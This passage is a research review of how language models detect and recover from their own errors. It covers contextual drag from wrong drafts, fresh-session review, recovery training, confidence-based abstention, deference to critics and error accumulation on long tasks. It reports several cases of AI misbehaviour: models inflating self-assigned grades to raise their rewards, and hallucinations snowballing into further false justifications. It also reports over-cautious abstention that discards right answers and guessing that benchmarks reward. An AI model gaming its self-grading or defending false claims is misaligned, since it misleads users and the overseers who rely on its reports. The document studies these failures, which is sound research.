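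A language model may be unable to fix an error even when given its location. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four fairly small open models solved fewer than 40% of problems when given the error's location. The paper still attributes poor self-correction mainly to a failure to detect errors during reasoning, because inserting a low confidence score into the text steered the models away from wrong paths.

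### Planted errors and natural ones

Tsui had a good reason for planting errors, because a model that corrects an error in a user's message must have the knowledge to correct the same error in its own reply. But a model's own errors are probably harder for it to recognise, since it may have made them because it lacks the knowledge needed to recognise them.

Tsui also tested models on their own uncorrected errors. When these errors appeared in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Eliminating the blind spot might therefore help with at most about a tenth of such errors.

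A model's recovery from a planted error is also hard to interpret, because the model may have reached the right answer without detecting the error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) places a false sum such as 3 + 4 = 6 in a model's reasoning to see whether the model can still recover. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes in tests of this kind: the model corrects the error, builds on it, or silently bypasses it and still reaches the right answer.

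Many natural errors also have no effect on the result. Tsui checked that the errors planted in one dataset led to wrong answers. By contrast, *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on problems from AIME, a US maths competition, and found that about 89% of its errors played no part in deriving the final answer. Often the model had abandoned the line of reasoning that contained them. Correcting those errors would make the reasoning tidier but the answers no more accurate. Models without reasoning training had much lower rates of unused errors on problems from the same competition.

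Errors that affect the answer can be hard to spot. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) studied a small reasoning model and found that its errors often arose early and spread through later steps that were consistent with each other. The model could sometimes still reach the right answer by continuing differently from the same point.

The answers to benchmark problems don't change, so these tests don't include beliefs that were true and later became false, such as a shop's old closing time. Accuracy scores also count every wrong answer as equally bad. And a model that only writes an answer can't discover an error by acting on it, as an agent with tools might.

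### Wrong drafts in the context

A model can detect an error and still be influenced by it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems from eight tasks covering maths, science, code and puzzles. Each model attempted the problems first without a draft, and then after reading one or two wrong drafts. The researchers told the models to check each draft before writing their own solutions.

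The wrong drafts typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. The table gives the average over four sets of competition maths problems for six of the models.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
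| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

The drops for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were much smaller, which suggests that stronger models are less susceptible to the effect. But the drafts came from weaker, open models, and GPT-5 might be more easily misled by its own mistakes. Cheng and colleagues also tested the closed models only on competition maths, because of the cost.

The experiment used only the 60 of 120 competition problems that the best open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Wrong drafts would probably do less harm on problems that a model nearly always solves, so an average user would probably see a smaller effect than these figures show.

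Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect on most tasks. Cheng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Game of 24, where a player must use arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. A program can compare the structures of two solutions by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. After reading a wrong draft, models wrote solutions closer to its structure than the ones they wrote without it, even when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong.

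Some models did better when they detected the error themselves. In attempts where the models correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the Nemotron models recovered most or all of their usual accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than usual. Because the researchers selected these attempts afterwards, the problems may have been easier, so the result does not show that detection caused the recovery.

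Contextual drag can make repeated self-review harmful. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually fell when it repeatedly revised its previous answer, but rose with the number of attempts when it wrote several independent answers and took the most common one. Training a model to start afresh after rejecting a draft also helped, as did rewriting or filtering the draft, but none of these fully restored the accuracy that models had without a draft.

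*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects in some strong models. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 38% worse on a test of spatial reasoning and 40% worse on coding when a wrong answer appeared earlier in the conversation. The tests were small, with 43 spatial problems and 50 coding problems that the model had already failed once. The difference may also be partly because Cheng and colleagues told the model to check the draft, whereas Nam and colleagues assumed a user who does not notice the mistake. Performance fell by at least another 14% when the same mistake appeared five times instead of once.

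### Review in a fresh session

One way to avoid both the blind spot and contextual drag is to start a new session that contains only the finished work. The reviewer then receives the errors as outside text, without the reasoning that led to them. Song tested this with 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors, and the same model reviewed them under four conditions.

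In the table, precision is the share of reported errors that were planted, recall is the share of planted errors found, and F1 combines the two.

| Review | What the reviewer could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Only the finished work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The original request and the finished work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
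| Second review in the same session | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the same session (*p* = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review in that session (*p* = 0.26). A fresh session therefore mainly helps someone who would otherwise ask the same session to review the work again. Even the best review missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

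The first version of Song's paper also claimed a significant advantage over a single review, but that result came from the first of three runs. Song later found that most of the error descriptions in another run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song excluded that run because the descriptions might not have been the model's real output. Including it would have made the difference significant (*p* = 0.043), so the comparison is fragile.

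A new session that was also given the original request scored lower than a single review in the old session, so starting a new session is not enough to improve review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) points out that the main comparison removes both the conversation and the request from the reviewer's context. It also describes a separate test by Song in which a second round of review increased false positives by 62% and lowered overall performance.

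The precision figures may be too low. Only planted errors counted as real, so if a review found a mistake that Claude had made while writing, that finding counted as a false alarm. But none of these comparisons measures how well a fresh session detects such mistakes.

### Training that teaches recovery

A model usually learns to reason by imitating correct solutions, which seldom show what to do after a mistake. Several groups have instead tried training models on the models' own failures. Nearly any extra training on suitable problems improves a model, so the results are easy to overstate unless the comparison is with a model that had a similar amount of ordinary training.

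Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, cut off failed solutions to maths problems partway through. The model then wrote up to five new endings for each, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer. They trained the model to produce these endings, but not the faulty beginnings, so that it would learn to recover without learning to repeat its mistakes.

Recovery training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025 from 30.0% to 37.5%. Ordinary training on the same number of correct solutions raised it to 34.7%, so recovery training added only 2.8 points beyond that. On Minerva, another maths test, ordinary training added 9.1 points and recovery training added another 1.1. A model twice the size showed the same pattern, with gains of 2.0 and 3.3 points over ordinary training.

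Some of these gains may not come from learning to recover from errors. The first half of a failed solution may not contain the error. Failed solutions also come more often from difficult problems, so the model may have benefited from training on harder problems.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each problem many times and training favours the attempts that succeed. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, 16 attempts produce less than one failure on average, so the model has little to learn from. For each such problem, Kim and colleagues made the model continue from the opening part of a rare failed attempt. They chose the length of that part so that about half of the new attempts would succeed.

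| Training problems | Average accuracy on five maths tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 40.6% |
| Nearly always solved, from the start | 40.7% |
| The full set of 7,500, from the start | 40.9% |
| New problems of medium difficulty, from the start | 44.0% |
| Nearly always solved, from wrong beginnings | 44.5% |

Training the model to continue from wrong beginnings raised its score by 3.9 points, but training it on new problems of medium difficulty raised the score by 3.4 without teaching recovery directly. Most of the improvement could therefore come from giving the model problems at the right level. Some more direct evidence of recovery is that the model's accuracy fell less than that of the comparison models when it had to continue from misleading early steps. It also gained less from correct early steps, because it had become more likely to abandon them. The same trade-off occurs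 when a model reviews work, since a model that fixes more errors may also spoil more correct work.

The largest gains come from tasks where a program can recognise every failure. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) trained small models to return to an earlier step when a path failed. In their main test, a model had to find a route through a network while seeing only the next available moves. A legal move could lead to a dead end several moves later, so the model had to work out which earlier choice to change.

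Training on failed paths raised the share of solved networks by 72.7 percentage points compared with training on correct solutions only. The gain was 17 to 18 points on small Sudoku puzzles and 13 points on rearranging stacks of blocks. An exact checker labelled the failures during training, and the dead ends in the network task were self-evident. These results show that models can learn where to return after a visible failure, but they provide little evidence about whether models can detect a hidden one.

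When a model backtracks in this system, the program removes the failed path from its context, which should reduce contextual drag. But a model with no record of its failure may repeat the mistake, so Beresnev and colleagues added a short note on what had failed and why, without restoring the whole path.

All three methods train models on their own failures, and artificial errors may be a poor substitute. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models to imitate corrections of artificial errors. The models did not learn to correct their own errors, even when the artificial ones covered a wide range of plausible mistakes. Nam and colleagues had more success using reinforcement learning on conversations that contained artificial errors. When the context included wrong answers, their models did 43 to 60% better than models trained with ordinary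 reinforcement learning. The two studies used different training methods and tests, so we can't tell which difference explains the results.

### Fewer failures or better recovery

Reasoning training could make a model more accurate by helping it make fewer mistakes or recover from more of them. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects in 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They compared models with and without reasoning training on six tests. GPT-4o, another language model, checked 15,282 responses for failures such as invalid inferences, factual errors and skipped steps.

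Their recovery rate is the share of responses with at least one failure that still reach the right answer.

| Test | Recovery without reasoning training | Recovery with reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 17.8% | 40.8% |
| VisualPuzzles (picture puzzles) | 8.4% | 23.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in many subjects) | 6.3% | 16.8% |
| MathVista (maths with images) | 47.5% | 45.9% |
| MMMU (knowledge with images) | 33.8% | 32.9% |
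| LogiQA2 (logical arguments) | 24.5% | 11.1% |

On the first three tests, the reasoning models recovered more than twice as often as the models without reasoning training. On MMLU-Pro they performed better despite making logical failures in more of their responses (51.1% compared with 41.4%). On MathVista and MMMU, both groups recovered about equally often, and the reasoning models did better because they made logical failures in fewer responses (32 to 45%, compared with 53 to 55%).

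A little arithmetic turns this into advice for a designer. Let *q* be the share of responses with a failure, *s* the recovery rate, and *c* the accuracy of responses without a failure, which was 96 to 99% for both kinds of model. Overall accuracy is

(1 − *q*)*c* + *qs*.

Suppose half of a model's responses contain a failure and *c* is 0.97. Raising recovery from 17.8% to 40.8%, the difference on MATH-500, increases accuracy from 57.4% to 68.9%. To reach the same accuracy by prevention alone, the designer would have to reduce the share of responses with a failure from 50% to about 35%.

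Preventing one percentage point of failures adds *c* − *s* points of accuracy, and raising recovery by one point adds *q*. Prevention therefore helps most when recovery is poor. In the example, preventing one point of failures initially adds 0.79 points, but it would add only 0.07 if recovery were already at 90%. Better recovery helps most when failures are common, and one more point of it initially adds 0.5 points in the example. The formula leaves out the resources each improvement requires, which could easily reverse the choice between them.

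Nyandwi and colleagues' measure of recovery has problems, however. Their list of failures includes shortcuts and lucky guesses, and a lucky guess is by definition a right answer, so some of what they count as recovery involves no detection or correction. This may explain the result on LogiQA2, where the models without reasoning training took more shortcuts that worked and scored 58.4%, compared with 54.1% for the reasoning models. GPT-4o was also given the correct answer when it marked the failures, which may have made it more likely to mark one in a response with a wrong final answer.

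Responses in which the model visibly revised a step provide more direct evidence. Among responses with a failure, those with such a revision were 39 percentage points more likely to end correctly. When one small reasoning model attempted the same maths problems eight times each, its attempts with a revision were about 27 percentage points more accurate than those without. Neither comparison proves that revising caused the success, but the second rules out the possibility that revisions are just more common on easier problems.

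The benefit of revision may shrink as models improve. In one family of image-reading models tested on MathVista, responses with a revision were 30 points more accurate than the others at 2 billion parameters, but only 5.9 points more accurate at 32 billion. The larger reasoning model still revised a step in 61.3% of its responses.

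## Measurements of a model's own confidence and the authority to give it

A review does harm when it changes right answers, so a model should ideally review only the answers most likely to be wrong. A signal that identified those answers would also help with error avoidance, because the model could abstain on them. Suppose a model has ten answers, three of them wrong. If its signal ranks the wrong answers lowest, the model can abstain on those three without losing a right answer, or check only those three. If the ranking is random, abstaining on the lowest three loses about two right answers and removes about one wrong one, and checking them finds only about one of the errors.

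Researchers often measure a confidence signal by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a signal no better than a coin toss and 1 for a perfect one.

Calibration is a separate property. A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and states 60% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to withhold.

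### Why tests reward guessing

Even a model with a good signal of its own confidence may not be rewarded for abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers train and compare models on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, abstaining never scores better than guessing, however unsure the model is.

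Suppose a test has 100 questions and gives one point for each right answer. A model is sure of 60 answers and gets them all right. For each of the other 40, its best guess has a 25% chance of being right. If it guesses on all 40, it gets 10 right and 30 wrong on average, for a total score of 70. An identical model that abstains on those 40 questions scores 60, even though it gives no wrong answers.

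Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, while abstaining still scores zero. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if the model guesses | Score if it abstains on 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
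| 0 (ordinary test) | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 62.5 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. A guess with a 25% chance of being right raises the expected score when the threshold is below 25%. Because the instructions state the threshold, a model can follow the same policy on every such test, answering when its confidence is above the threshold. If the test didn't state the penalty, the model would have to guess how cautious to be.

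Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scale might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained false claims. They therefore think that adding more tests for false claims won't help much while the main tests continue to reward guessing. Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises its expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

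They also argue that some errors would arise even if a model's training text contained no mistakes. Nothing about a person reveals their birthday, so a model can only learn it from a text that mentions it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer, but later training has to teach it when to do so.

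This argument about incentives is convincing, but it rests on an analysis of scoring rules rather than an experiment that changed the rules and retrained a model.

### Models that ignore the penalty

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing models respond to a stated penalty for wrong answers. They told models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a given number of points, which they varied from 0.1 to 100. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. Telling them to use their own confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

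Wang and colleagues then had a simple program, rather than the models, decide when to abstain. The program compared each model's stated confidence with the right threshold for the penalty and abstained when the confidence was too low. The table gives results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions. The results are averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled to the size of the penalty.

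| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score when the program decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.85 | −0.17 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. The failure to act is clear, but this test is weak evidence that the models have such information. All the scores in the last column are below zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have scored higher. The program may have helped mainly by abstaining more often, which requires no information about which answers are wrong. The models' stated confidence on these questions was also far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's differed from its accuracy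 by an average of 84 percentage points.

### What abstention costs

Other experiments have found that models do use their confidence when deciding whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. They measured its confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, adjusted using separate questions to match its accuracy. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

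| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had to answer | 637 | 363 | – |
| GPT-4o could abstain | 300 | 134 | 566 |

GPT-4o abstained less often as its earlier confidence rose, and at about 77% confidence it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or wording did.

However, by abstaining, GPT-4o lost more right answers (337) than it avoided wrong ones (229). That exchange is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. GPT-4o also chose poorly where to abstain. If it had abstained on the same number of questions, 566, at random, it would have kept about 276 right answers, only 24 fewer than it did.

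The instructions probably account for some of this. They included a false warning to GPT-4o that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, and the advice that it was better to be safe than sorry. So these figures measure the loss from abstention for one older model under a very cautious prompt, and a better prompt might reduce it.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal state of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question, separately for high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. Adding this difference to the model's activations on new questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. The abstention rate ranged from 7.0% at the strongest addition to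 66.5% at the strongest subtraction.

This shows that something in the model's internal state controls abstention, but it may not be confidence alone. The researchers sorted the questions into high and low confidence by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the difference they added may partly represent a tendency to abstain.

They also told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, and GPT-4o did abstain more as the threshold rose. But it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

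The two groups' results are easier to reconcile than they look, because Kumaran and colleagues stated a threshold, while Wang and colleagues stated a penalty, from which a model has to work out the threshold itself. The prompt's wording also matters a great deal. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that worked. They also left out a Llama model because it abstained only 4% of the time. Their experiments show that some models can use confidence to decide when to abstain, but not that a model will usually do so when a user warns it that mistakes have serious consequences.

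### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Users of many commercial models can't see the probabilities behind an answer and can only ask the model how confident it is. The number it gives could just repeat the probabilities that produced the answer, or it could come from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question (*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, 2026).

Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that a model's stated confidence reflects an evaluation partly separate from its token probabilities. The two were only loosely correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict abstention even when the other was known. But stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

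*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and had to decide whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". If stated confidence were only an estimate of whether the answer is right, it should predict the model's decision about as well as it predicts correctness.

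Four models that answered without first reasoning at length rated their confidence in words such as "almost certain". These ratings had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65 for correctness, and their AUROC for the decision was 0.05 to 0.26 higher. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 for correctness and usually predicted the decision about equally well. In four models that did reason first, stated confidence also predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness.

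This gap could arise simply because a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below some threshold. The confidence would then predict the decision very well even if it were only a poor estimate of correctness. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, but predicted correctness hardly better than chance. A stated confidence of 90% may therefore mainly indicate how likely the model is to answer rather than abstain. A designer who can see the token probabilities should probably use those to decide which answers to check.

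### What a model contains, uses and can report

A model may contain a good signal about its errors that doesn't affect its answers or its reports. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli 2026), the philosopher Eno Agolli distinguishes between information about errors that a system contains, information that affects which conclusions it keeps, and information available to its self-assessment, which judges whether those conclusions are justified.

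Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that language models contain any such information. They describe a model's output as a random walk through likely words. On their account, nothing inside the model separates a true continuation from a false one, because both come from the same probability distribution, and making a model larger only makes it more fluent.

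The strong form of this claim conflicts with the evidence. Agolli reports a 2025 study in which Orgad and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was right. For one model on one set of questions, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.85, while asking the model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.74. Sometimes the activations indicated the right answer even though the model consistently gave a wrong one.

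These classifiers worked much less well on kinds of question they had not trained on, and most of their success on those questions could come from token probabilities alone. Kumaran and colleagues could predict much of Gemma's stated confidence and its token probabilities from its activations just before it answered, but their AUROC for correctness was only 0.59. Orgad and colleagues used activations at the words of the answer itself, which may partly explain why they had more success. Models contain information about their errors, but nobody has found a truth signal that works for every subject.

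A model can fail to use information it contains. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then made further false claims to justify it. When asked separately, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%.

According to Agolli, a 2025 study by Kumaran and colleagues found that models readily gave up low-confidence answers when they received contrary advice, but abruptly became resistant above a certain level of confidence. This threshold could be useful if confidence tracked correctness well. But in the same study, a model became more confident in an answer simply because it saw that it had given that answer before, and models gave contrary advice too much weight.

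Reports about internal states are the least reliable. Agolli describes a 2025 experiment in which Jack Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and asked the model about its own state. The most capable models he tested identified the concept on about 20% of trials under the best conditions. Lindsey called this a limited form of introspective awareness. Also in 2025, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour. These models predicted that behaviour better than other models trained on it, but only on simple tasks.

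These gaps are a problem for a designer who wants a model to follow its own criticism, because the part of the model that writes the criticism may have less information about the error than the part that produced the answer.

### Why deferring to a reliable critic looks right

Agolli gives the example of an agent that examines a software library and concludes, by sound reasoning, that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. A reviewer with an excellent record then warns that such investigations are usually faulty, but doesn't point to any mistake. The warning is misleading this time, but the agent can't know that.

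The library's code is first-order evidence because it bears directly on whether an attacker could exploit the function. The warning is higher-order evidence because it bears on whether the agent reasoned well. Some philosophers think the warning removes the justification that the code provided, so the agent should drop its conclusion. Michael Titelbaum argues that a misleading warning cannot make it rational to misjudge what the evidence supports, so the agent should keep its conclusion and reject the warning. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio thinks the code can still justify the conclusion while the warning justifies believing that the conclusion is unjustified.

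An agent is epistemically akratic if it believes something and also believes that it is not justified in believing it. One objection to allowing this is that the agent could dismiss any criticism by reasoning that its conclusion is true and that any warning to the contrary must therefore be misleading.

A designer can avoid this dispute by asking which policy works best. Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that each received a warning, where warnings are right nine times out of ten. Of these conclusions, 900 are ill-founded, meaning they came from faulty reasoning, and 100 are well-founded. Keeping a well-founded conclusion earns 1 point, keeping an ill-founded one loses 1, and giving a conclusion up scores 0.

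An agent that always defers to the warnings gives up all 1,000 conclusions and scores 0, while one that ignores them keeps every conclusion and scores 100 − 900 = −800. An agent that can't tell good warnings from bad ones should therefore defer.

Lasonen-Aarnio makes a similar argument about people. It would be better still to give up a belief only when the warning was right, but she thinks people can't normally do this because they would have to be sensitive to a mistake they had failed to detect. Agolli replies that a machine might be able to do it, since the process that decides which conclusions to keep may use information that the machine's self-assessment lacks.

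### When the critic overrules a better signal

Suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present for 95 of the 100 well-founded conclusions and 45 of the 900 ill-founded ones. If it keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it keeps 140 and scores 95 − 45 = 50, which is better than deferring.

The agent's self-assessment can't use this signal, but it has its own check. It approves a conclusion when the check is favourable and rejects it otherwise. The 1,000 conclusions divide as follows.

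| Internal signal | Self-assessment | Well-founded | Ill-founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, because it approves 40 well-founded ones and rejects 880 ill-founded ones. Giving it a veto, a rule that withdraws every conclusion it rejects, would still lower the agent's score from 50 to 37, because the agent would keep only the 39 conclusions in the top row.

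The veto makes results worse because it changes the outcome only when the agent would otherwise keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. The self-assessment is wrong in 57 of these 101 cases. Its high overall accuracy comes mostly from the 836 ill-founded conclusions in the bottom row, which the agent would have given up anyway.

Similarly, a spelling checker is right about nearly every word in a letter, but it is usually wrong when it marks a surname that the writer has copied from a passport. Replacing every marked word would therefore add mistakes to the letter.

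An agent can't tell from the conflict alone whether its conclusion or its self-assessment is wrong. In another of Agolli's examples, an auditing agent concludes that someone paid an invoice twice, because two entries in the accounts have the same identifier. Like the agent with the software library, it keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. But identifiers in these accounts are not unique, so the self-assessment is correct and the agent should drop the conclusion.

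Rewarding an agent in training whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree does not solve the problem, because the agent could learn to approve every conclusion it keeps. That would remove every conflict but make the self-assessments useless. Agolli cites a 2025 study by Africa and Ting in which the grades models gave themselves determined their rewards, and the grades rose without a matching rise in accuracy.

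### Checking instead of withdrawing

Agolli proposes that a negative self-assessment should prompt an agent to scrutinize a conclusion further, but not automatically withdraw it. A designer should give the self-assessment a veto only with evidence that the veto improves the choice among the conclusions the agent would otherwise keep.

Suppose the agent reports its conclusions to other investigators and can run an extra check that always reveals whether a conclusion is well-founded but lowers its score by 0.2 points. The first column of scores below uses Agolli's numbers. In the second, reporting an ill-founded conclusion loses twice as many points as reporting a well-founded one gains.

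| What the agent does | Score if a bad report loses 1 | Score if a bad report loses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws all 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports the 140 with the signal | 50 | 5 |
| Reports only the 39 that the self-assessment also approves | 37 | 36 |
| Checks all 140 and reports those that pass | 67 | 67 |
| Reports the 39, and checks the 101 disputed ones | 73.8 | 72.8 |

Checking only the disputed conclusions scores best in both columns. Of these conclusions, 44% are ill-founded, so a check is worth 0.2 points, whereas only one of the 39 approved conclusions is ill-founded. The self-assessment is too unreliable to use for deciding whether to keep a disputed conclusion, but its objections show which conclusions are worth checking.

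The case against the veto is much easier to overturn. When a bad report loses 2 points, the veto scores 36 and following the signal scores 5. The veto becomes the better policy once an ill-founded conclusion does about 1.3 times as much harm as a well-founded one does good. Agolli lists the equal weights among the example's assumptions. In many real cases, such as reporting a security flaw that would lead someone to shut down a hospital's computers, the harm from a mistake could easily exceed that ratio. In such cases, the agent should obey its critic if there is no time for a check.

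Agolli's signal is also very good, with an AUROC of 0.95 compared with 0.85 for Orgad and colleagues' classifier. A signal that was present for 85% of the well-founded conclusions and 15% of the ill-founded ones would have an AUROC of 0.85, and following it would score 85 − 135 = −50, worse than deferring to every warning. A graded signal could still beat deference if the agent kept only the conclusions with the strongest signal, but the gain would be smaller.

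### The defender's reply and the missing evidence

Someone who favours the veto can accept this arithmetic and still object that an agent that disregards its own judgement seems to have a bad habit, even if the habit helps in this example. Lasonen-Aarnio makes this criticism of people who act against their own judgement, arguing that they would do so just as readily when the judgement was right. Agolli answers that the agent in the example is selective. Among the conclusions its self-assessment rejects, it keeps 57 of the 60 well-founded ones and only 44 of the 880 ill-founded ones.

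A defender could also argue that the real fault is a badly informed critic. If the self-assessment could use the internal signal, it would rate the 101 disputed conclusions as more likely well-founded than not, and the conflict would disappear. Agolli agrees that sharing the information is the right repair, as long as the self-assessment keeps its own checks and can still reach a different result. Both sides can therefore accept that a well-informed critic should have authority, but they disagree about what to do until the critic is well informed.

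Agolli also accepts that no study has shown a current system to be like the agent in the example. The experiments on internal signals measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning was sound, and a model can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning. No study has shown that a signal of sound reasoning affects which conclusions a model keeps after a credible warning, even though the model cannot use that signal to assess itself. Kumaran and colleagues found only a partial separation between stated confidence and token probabilities, and both predicted abstention.

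To test the idea, Agolli suggests collecting investigations whose soundness is already known, including some that reached true conclusions through faulty reasoning and some that reached false conclusions through sound reasoning about misleading data. Researchers would then add warnings, some accurate and some not, and look only at the conclusions that the self-assessment rejects. In the example, 880 of these are ill-founded and 60 are well-founded. With equal stakes, the signal is therefore worth following only if it is at least 14.7 times as likely to accompany a well-founded conclusion as an ill-founded one. In the example it is 19 times as likely, but nobody has measured this ratio for a language model.

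## Trials of prevention and recovery on long tasks

Most of the language model tests described so far ended with a single answer. An agent on a long task may take hundreds of steps, each relying on the ones before, so one early mistake can ruin everything that follows.

### How small errors add up

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *p*^*n*. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake.

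| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | practically 0 |
| 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

A designer can improve these chances by preventing mistakes or by repairing them. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps. Preventing nine-tenths of those mistakes raises its chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%. A check that finds and repairs nine-tenths of them before the next step begins has the same effect.

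Prevention and recovery differ when the check comes well after the mistake. By then the agent may have built 50 more steps on it, or sent a payment that it can't reverse. Longer tasks create more opportunities for both, so a designer has to know how late an error can be found and still be repaired.

The table's figures are too pessimistic for many real tasks because they assume that any mistake makes the whole task fail. A travel plan can still work with a misspelled street name, and most of the errors in DeepSeek-R1's maths reasoning did not change its final answers. But some tasks require every step to be right, and on those even a very good model needs help preventing errors or recovering from them.

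### Voting, and errors in common

In 1956 John von Neumann published a method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. In its simplest form, three parts do the same calculation and the machine takes the majority answer. Suppose each part independently gets a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time. All three are wrong with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. With five parts, this falls to 0.9%.

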